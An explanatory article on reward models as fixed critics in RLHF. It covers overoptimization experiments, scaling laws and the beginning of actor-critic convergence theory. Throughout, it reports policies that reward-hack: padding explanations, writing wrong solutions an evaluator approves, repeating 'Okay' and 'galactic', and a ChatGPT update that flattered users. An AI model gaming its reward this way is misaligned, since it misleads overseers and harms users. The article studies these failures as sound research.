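# Can a fixed critic stay trustworthy when a learned actor optimizes against it?

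## Actors, critics and reward models, and what it means to hold one fixed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. Many reinforcement learning methods use an actor and a critic. The actor, also called the policy, is the rule that gives each available action a probability. The critic is a learned function that scores the actor's actions, and the actor learns from those scores.

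This division found a new use in training large language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect these comparisons, fit a critic to them (the reward model), and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

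Usually, the reward model stops learning before the actor starts. Its scores are estimates based mostly on answers the language model gave before this training, and each update then moves the actor toward whatever the reward model scores highest. Theorists have studied coupled learners for decades, but much of that work assumes that the critic keeps adjusting to the actor, which a fixed reward model does not do.

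### Rewards, values and where a policy spends its time

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation. An action $a$ is a choice available to the actor in that state, and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the action leads to each next state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number that the environment returns immediately. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps.

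The return is the discounted total along one run,

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the value function is the return to expect, on average, from a given state under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G \mid s_0=s\big].$$

The closely related Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, also fixes the first action and lets the policy choose the rest. Both functions depend on the policy as well as the state. A beginner may lose a chess position that a grandmaster would win, so if $\pi$ changes, the correct value changes too, even though the board and the rules stay the same.

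The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to write a policy's whole performance as a weighted average of rewards, $J(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Training leaves $r$ alone and shifts the weights. If the actor trains on a learned proxy reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$, the gap between apparent and real performance is

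$$J(\pi,\hat r)-J(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big),$$

so an error in the critic costs nothing while the policy never goes there, and its full size once the policy goes nowhere else.

Text generation fits this frame in two ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the fine-grained version, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Everything about this process is known except the reward, which developers have to learn from data. Since responses end, $\gamma$ can be set to 1, in which case a correct answer of 300,000 tokens counts as much as one of 300. The coarser version treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. Much RLHF work adopts this version,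 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). There is no later state, so for any one prompt the occupancy measure is the probability of each response.

### Turning comparisons into a score

To fit a reward model, developers show a labeler two or more responses to a prompt $x$ and record which one wins. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these choices to scores. It takes the chance that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ to be

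$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 points gives it 98%. Fitting adjusts $\hat r$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$. The reward model is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the number at the last token, both in training and in later use.

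Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. This doesn't affect ranking, but a score of 4 means something only relative to the scores of other responses, and a reward model has no built-in zero that marks unfamiliar text.

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models from OpenAI, which Ouyang and colleagues presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To test whether the reward models generalized to other people, the team divided its labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups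 and 69.6% of choices by held-out labelers. Both results are respectable, since the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. But the test doesn't measure how accurate the reward models are when a different policy writes the responses.

### Three responses and a critic that is nearly always right

A toy example shows how little we can conclude from such an accuracy figure. Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt. The base policy is the model before optimization, and the critic is trained on its outputs.

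| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| odd | 0.01 | −2 | 4 |

The base policy earns an average true reward of $0.60\times 0+0.39\times 1+0.01\times(-2)=0.37$. Now draw two responses from it, discard the pair if they match, and ask the proxy which is better. About 96% of the remaining pairs set "plain" against "good", and the proxy ranks all of those correctly. It gets every pair containing "odd" wrong, but such pairs make up only 4% of the total. (The figure is not comparable with InstructGPT's 72%, because human labels are noisy and the true rewards here are not.)

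An actor that maximizes the proxy without restriction always answers "odd". Its proxy reward is 4, but its true reward is −2. An untrained actor has a true reward of 0.37, and one that always answers "good" has a true reward of 1.

The example assumes the error without explaining it. In a real system, "odd" would stand for many unusual responses, each so rare under the base policy that labelers have compared few or none of them, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores them. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy in the example meets this definition, with a correlation of about 0.46.

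How far has a policy moved from the base policy $\pi_0$? Two measures recur throughout the theory. For a single prompt they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\Big)^2 .$$

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the policies agree. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. Chi-squared divergence squares that ratio instead of taking its logarithm, so it grows much more when a rare response becomes common. It is never smaller than KL. In the example, always answering "good" has a KL divergence of 0.94 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.56, while always answering "odd" has 4.6 and 99. The bad policy is therefore about five times as far away as the good one under KL, and about 63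 times as far under chi-squared.

### Preference training with PPO has two critics

InstructGPT's actor learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and clips any update that would change a response's probability too abruptly. Leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text prediction, the quantity it maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

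where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after fine-tuning on example answers and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs.

That formula includes one critic, the reward model, but the running system also has a second, the value function. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists the four networks that a minimal PPO setup keeps in memory: the actor, which learns; a frozen copy of the starting policy, used for the KL term; the frozen reward model; and the value function, which starts with the reward model's weights but keeps learning.

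The reward model grades a finished response. Because the grade arrives only once, after perhaps hundreds of tokens, it doesn't show which tokens helped. The value function addresses this by predicting the final score from a partial response. PPO compares the outcome with that prediction and makes a token more likely if the outcome was better. In the simplest setting, with no discounting, the comparison is the final score minus the prediction. After each batch, training moves the value function's predictions closer to the returns the current policy obtained.

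Errors in the two critics also have different effects. An error in the reward model changes the average direction of the actor's updates. A forecast that depends only on the text before a token acts as a baseline, so in the simplest setting its errors make the updates noisier but leave their average direction unchanged. This noise matters in practice. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) suggests that a value function may lag behind a changing policy and so add noise to the training signal, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's value functions distinguish between whole responses but fail to track changes in value within one response.

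The moving critic cannot correct the frozen reward model either, because the reward model supplies the moving critic's targets. In the toy case, a perfectly trained value function for an actor that always says "odd" predicts 4, which is an accurate forecast of the reward model's score but not of what that score is meant to measure.

Not every current system has both critics. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. Instead, it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the others in the group. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. Where a program can check the answers, the reward model can be dropped too. But if a GRPO run takes its rewards from a frozen reward model, its only critic is fixed.

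### What "fixed" can mean

Most discussion of RLHF concerns a frozen reward model, which developers fit once and the actor trains against to the end. The reward model is meant to estimate the quality of a response throughout, but the mixture of responses it has to score changes as the actor trains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents preference training for image generators in the same way, as an optimization "with Fixed Reward" in which a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original generator.

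Freezing a value function raises a further problem. $V^{\pi}$ predicts the outcome if $\pi$ continues, so a value function that was exactly right for last week's policy can be wrong for this week's, even on familiar text. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics using PPO and a program that checked answers. Late in the run, they deliberately froze the value function and continued training with its output as the only reward. On a finished solution, the frozen value function is in effect a reward model for correctness, because there is nothing left to forecast, but on an unfinished one it still forecasts how an older policy would have continued. More than a quarter of the training responses in the main runs hit the length limit.

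The critic reliably distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. The chance that it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one was 0.94 on outputs from an early policy and 0.96 on outputs from a late one, and in the healthy runs this ranking ability showed no significant trend over 310 further steps. Its raw score was still a bad reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, and an actor trained on that score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues got stable training, with performance at about the level of PPO with checked answers, only after they subtracted a correction for length and rounded the result to 0 or 1.

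"Fixed" can also mean held constant for one round of training and then refit. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the loop from the 2017 work that introduced RLHF in its modern form: sample comparisons of the actor's recent behavior, refit the reward model, train the actor, and repeat. Ouyang and colleagues say in their InstructGPT paper that their steps can repeat in the same way, though most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The important variable is how much the actor changes between refits. A round that lasts for all of training gives the standard frozen reward model, while a round that lasts a single batch gives the update schedule of PPO's value function.

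### What "trustworthy" can mean, and why settling down is not enough

The 96% in the toy case is accuracy on the base policy's outputs. Tests on held-out comparisons usually measure this kind of accuracy, which is the easiest to obtain because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

Accuracy on the current policy's outputs is a different quantity, and it can collapse without any change to the critic. Suppose training has shifted the three probabilities to 0.2 for "plain", 0.4 for "good" and 0.4 for "odd". Pairs of "plain" and "good", the only ones the proxy ranks correctly, now make up just 25% of distinct pairs. The proxy's average score for the policy has risen from 0.43 to 2.0, while the true average has fallen from 0.37 to −0.4. Detecting this requires new labels on new outputs, because the critic's accuracy on the original test set would not change.

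A designer may care less about the critic's accuracy than about whether training on it produces a policy at least as good as the base policy, that is, whether $J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_0,r)$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold to define reward hacking. A policy hacks a reasonable proxy if optimizing that proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had. Later work such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example, the proxy is average vehicle speed, which correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained on this proxy learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

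This definition sets a low threshold for the true reward. If the true reward climbs to 0.9 in training and then falls to 0.5 while the proxy keeps rising, that is overoptimization, but it is not hacking by this definition because 0.5 is still above 0.37. A very inaccurate critic can also lead to a good outcome. If the critic gives "odd" a proxy reward of −50, its error on that answer is 48 points instead of 6, yet the best policy under that proxy always answers "good". Underestimating a bad answer only steers the actor away from it, whereas overestimating it can lead the actor to choose it.

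Stability is a separate property: training is stable if the policy eventually stops changing and does not oscillate or blow up. The toy case is stable. With one adjustable parameter per response and small, exact gradient steps on the proxy, about 99% of the probability that first leaves "plain" goes to "good", because "good" is more common than "odd". The true reward climbs past 0.9. Then, with little left to gain from "good", the probability of "odd" starts to grow, and the policy converges smoothly to a true reward of −2. A theorem that guarantees convergence would hold throughout this run, even while the true reward falls.

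Something like this happened in a real training run by Li and colleagues. They had traced earlier instability in their training to oversized policy updates and fixed it by taking one gradient step per batch. With that fix in place, they trained one actor on the frozen value function's raw score and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. At the start, fewer than 1% of solutions finished within that cap. The share of training problems the actor solved within the cap rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy on held-out competition problems, with a limit of 12,288 tokens, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

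## What policies do to a frozen reward model in experiments

A direct way to test a learned reward is to freeze it and train a new policy on it from scratch. If the reward model has captured the task, the new policy should learn the task about as well as the original did.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran this test on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their usual method follows the 2017 loop, in which the reward model keeps learning alongside the agent. An annotator compares up to 6,800 pairs of gameplay clips, each clip about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so the game score served as the true reward. For the test, the team froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

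The fresh agent did not do significantly better in any game, although having a finished reward model from its first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward in those three games climbed steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated. During joint training, such lapses were temporary because the new behavior appeared in the next batch of clips and the annotator marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. The evidence is thin in places, since the published failure curves show one run per game. The three games are also the ones the team had added because exploration in them is hard.

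### More training, worse reward model

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) built their study *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* around this test. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and the agent that later trains on the frozen reward the relearner. Their main environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. The true reward is close to a linear function of the robot's readings and movements, so a neural network should represent it easily.

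The team varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five relearners on each frozen reward model. Samplers with more training earned a higher true return, but the relearners trained on their reward models performed worse. Choosing a reward model by the performance of the policy trained alongside it would therefore have led to the wrong choice in this experiment.

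McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from the training data. A sampler with 8 million steps spends most of its time running well, so nearly all the clips in its comparisons show good running. The reward model therefore gets little data on bad movement or on the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out moving badly, where this reward model has the least data. With the 1-million-step budget, the clips covered the range of true rewards much more evenly. The explanation is plausible, but a larger budget did not significantly worsen relearning in their small gridworlds.

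One of those gridworlds shows how missing data can mislead a policy. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler soon stays inside, so the data contain few visits to the outer room and barely constrain the network's scores there. Sometimes the network scores an outside square higher than any inside square, and the best policy under that reward goes to that square and stays there. With a single network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks' scores, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The five networks make different mistakes outside their data, so averaging lowers most of the wrongly high scores. The sampler performed about equally well with one network or five, so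 its returns didn't reveal the problem.

A relearner starts with random behavior and has to pass through situations that the sampler left behind long ago, whereas a language model starts close to the critic's training data and moves away from them. In both cases the problem is poor coverage, meaning those data don't represent what the policy now does.

### A large reward model in place of people

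Following this process in a language model requires measuring the true reward at many points during training, and collecting human labels each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each frozen proxy and measured the policy's gold score throughout training.

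They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling does no training at all: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favorite. The KL divergence from the original policy is then $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and found that a simple formula described the gold score in each case:

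$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Both scores are relative to the initial policy, which counts as zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ stands for the gain that each unit of distance would bring if nothing went wrong, and $\beta$ for how fast that gain erodes as the policy moves away. (The two methods have separate values of each. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't trust it for very small distances.) A little calculus gives the shape of each curve:

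| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance where all the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

On the fitted curves, the gain from best-of-$n$ falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

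Random error in the proxy isn't enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, and that rate never turns negative. Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to $\alpha$ and attribute most of $\beta$ to errors that grow as responses become less like the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it saw but stops being true for very long ones.

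Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed with proxy size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 stayed close to chance whatever their size. The best-of-$n$ formula, which the team chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed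 safe for another.

### What later work changed

The rise and fall has replicated well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models to test ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Policies trained on a single reward model overoptimized it with or without the noise. With noisy labels, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also reduced performance significantly.

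The hump is much better established than the exact formulas, including the logarithm in the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies that curve to methods that train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model. The curve fits well with GPT-4's win-rate judgments as the gold measure, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues gave for best-of-$n$, fits about equally well.

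Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Picking the best of $n$ gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ and moves the policy by a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, which is where the square root of KL comes from. Now suppose the developers have $M$ comparisons. These involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so no method can do better than choose the best of those $2M$. For a KL budget $K$, and leaving out a factor for how widely the comparisons apply across prompts, the gain is therefore limited to roughly

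$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further from the base policy cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although plain $\log M$ did almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs to be tested on policies trained against the proxy.

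### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Developers would like to choose the reward model with the best validation accuracy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested that rule in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using language models that compare two responses and write out a verdict. For a creative writing task, they trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes on Reddit stories, then used it to label story pairs for training smaller judges. Some judges gave a verdict at once, while others wrote out their reasoning first. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy became more likely to write stories like the winner.

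The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak score under the gold model than those trained with reasoning judges. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise wins, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

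A comparison within one judge's training avoids that problem. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate at step 250 and 82.3% accurate at step 300, yet the earlier version produced the better policy. Overtraining the policy also mattered. With a fully trained reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 Elo but had dropped to 501 by step 460 of its own training. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge that was only about 60% accurate was at 542 by then, though it never came near 803.

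Judge accuracy still helps. Policies reached higher peaks with trained judges than with untrained ones, and a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The effect of policy size looks less reassuring than it did in 2022. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance in KL divergence, because larger policies may cover the same distance in fewer steps. But the earlier peak matters to a developer who uses the step count to decide when to stop training.

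In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward comes from an evaluator, a language model that answers questions about each solution. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

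### How much can a synthetic "true" reward show?

The gold model in these experiments is also a learned critic. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model judge 80 pairs of stories from their best policies, the direct judges' policies won 42, close to an even split. The original gold model gave direct verdicts and came from the same model family as the judges, so it may have shared some of the direct judges' preferences. Its high ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The reversal holds under the original gold model, but whether human readers would see it is unknown.

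Gao and colleagues note that their design captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between labels and what people want. The Atari work gives some idea of the second mismatch. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their labeling program with human annotators, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because people tried to guide the agent by favoring promising moves and the agent got stuck repeating them. Proxy and gold models may also make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the gold score would understate the damage.

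Still, overoptimization doesn't depend on human inconsistency, though inconsistency may make it worse. In Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the labels were perfectly consistent and came from a function that a neural network of moderate size computes exactly, yet policies overoptimized the proxies.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned gold model with an exact calculation of the true reward. Their 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features count. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and no others. The team trained the model on flawed versions of this reward and scored every output with the exact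 version.

One flawed version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize extra features, and the model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three decided the outcome. The proxy reward ended at 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87. A second flawed version, which also did not penalize needless citations, failed in the same way.

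Other errors did different harm, or none. Random noise weakened learning. A reward that checked only the allow-or-block decision reached its maximum almost at once, leaving nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Errors that left the ranking of explanations nearly correct did no damage. The padding reward did damage in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied too much to predict. These flawed rewards were mostly hand-built, so the experiment is little evidence of how often a learned reward model makes each kind of error. It does show that the errors a policy exploits are those that overrate something the policy can easily do more of.

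### Counseling, fiction and a ChatGPT update

Learned preference models in current use have such errors too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, each with its own reward model, and used an outside benchmark to estimate true quality. The results given here are from runs without Dynalize, the method the paper tests, which adds penalties for bad habits as they appear. The counseling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments. Its score kept rising through training, while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

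In both runs, the policy began repeating the same words across replies. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the other run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others start the same way. The largest drop on the counseling benchmark was in the category for natural, non-formulaic replies. Repetition also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

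A related problem appeared in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

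Parts of this match the experiments closely. Thumbs ratings usually track quality, but they can also favor agreeable answers, and training pushed the model toward them. The model did well on the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but the trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the training signal. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off.

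But this case is weak evidence about frozen reward models. OpenAI trained on several reward signals and had changed the mix. It has not published curves of proxy and true reward for the update, and it doesn't say in its account whether any reward model stayed fixed or whether an earlier checkpoint was better. The fault it describes was in what the signals rewarded and how much weight each one had. Retraining a reward model on fresh thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could easily have reproduced the bias.

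## Why actor-critic learning converges, and which conditions a frozen reward model breaks

A reward model is a critic, and actor-critic learning has convergence theorems. Whether those theorems show that training against a reward model is safe depends on what they assume about the critic. If they do show this, the failures seen in experiments could be explained by poor settings or too little data.

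The classic theorem comes from Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2003). Their actor and critic learn at the same time from one continuous stream of experience, and the goal is the highest average reward per step instead of a discounted total. (Their paper minimizes costs, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. They note that the discounted case is similar and a little simpler.)

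### Two learners at two speeds

Let $\theta$ be the actor's parameters, and let $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ be the share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ over the long run. The average reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\theta(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. In this setting, $Q_\theta(s,a)$ measures how much more reward than usual the policy can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on as normal. A standard formula gives the direction in which the average reward rises fastest:

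$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\theta(s,a)\,Q_\theta(s,a)\,\psi_\theta(s,a),\qquad \psi_\theta(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The vector $\psi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of parameter change that increases the probability of action $a$ fastest. The update moves the parameters along each action's vector by an amount that depends on that action's Q-value.

The actor doesn't know $Q_\theta$, so the critic approximates it with a weighted sum of features, $\hat Q_w(s,a)=\sum_j w_j\phi_j(s,a)$. It learns the weights by temporal-difference learning. Suppose the actor takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, and then takes action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The temporal difference is

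$$\delta=r-\rho+\hat Q_w(s',a')-\hat Q_w(s,a),$$

where $\rho$ is a running estimate of the average reward. A positive $\delta$ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. Both learners then update:

$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+\eta^{\text{c}}(r-\rho),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta^{\text{c}}\,\delta\,z,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta^{\text{a}}\,\Gamma(w)\,\hat Q_w(s',a')\,\psi_\theta(s',a').$$

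The vector $z$ records features from recent steps, so the critic can use one prediction error to correct several earlier predictions. The setting $\lambda$ determines how long the record lasts. It fades at every step when $\lambda$ is below 1, and covers every step since the last visit to a chosen reference state when $\lambda$ is 1. The factor $\Gamma(w)$ shrinks the actor's step when the critic's weights are large.

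The step sizes $\eta^{\text{c}}$ for the critic and $\eta^{\text{a}}$ for the actor both shrink over time. They have to satisfy

$$\sum_k\eta^{\text{a}}_k=\sum_k\eta^{\text{c}}_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\eta^{\text{a}}_k)^2<\infty,\quad \sum_k(\eta^{\text{c}}_k)^2<\infty,\qquad \sum_k\Big(\frac{\eta^{\text{a}}_k}{\eta^{\text{c}}_k}\Big)^d<\infty$$

for some positive $d$. Because the plain sums are infinite, neither learner can run out of movement before it reaches its target, however far away it started. The finite sums of squares make the random noise average out. The last condition forces the actor's step size to become negligible compared with the critic's. For example, steps of $1/k$ for the actor and $1/k^{2/3}$ for the critic meet all of these conditions. The actor's step is a tenth of the critic's at step 1,000 and a hundredth at step 1,000,000.

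A one-number model shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that at every step the critic closes a fraction $c$ of the gap between its estimate and the right answer, while the actor's movement shifts the right answer by $av$, where $a$ is the actor's step size. The gap $g$ then follows $g\leftarrow(1-c)g+av$ and settles at

$$g=\frac{a}{c}\,v.$$

The critic always lags behind the current policy, but the lag is proportional to the ratio of the step sizes and disappears if that ratio goes to zero. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove the general version. For any fixed $\theta$, the critic's weights would converge to some $\bar w(\theta)$. If the actor moves slowly, the difference between $w_k$ and $\bar w(\theta_k)$ still goes to zero with probability 1. On the actor's timescale, the critic has almost finished learning about the current policy at every moment. This arrangement is called timescale separation.

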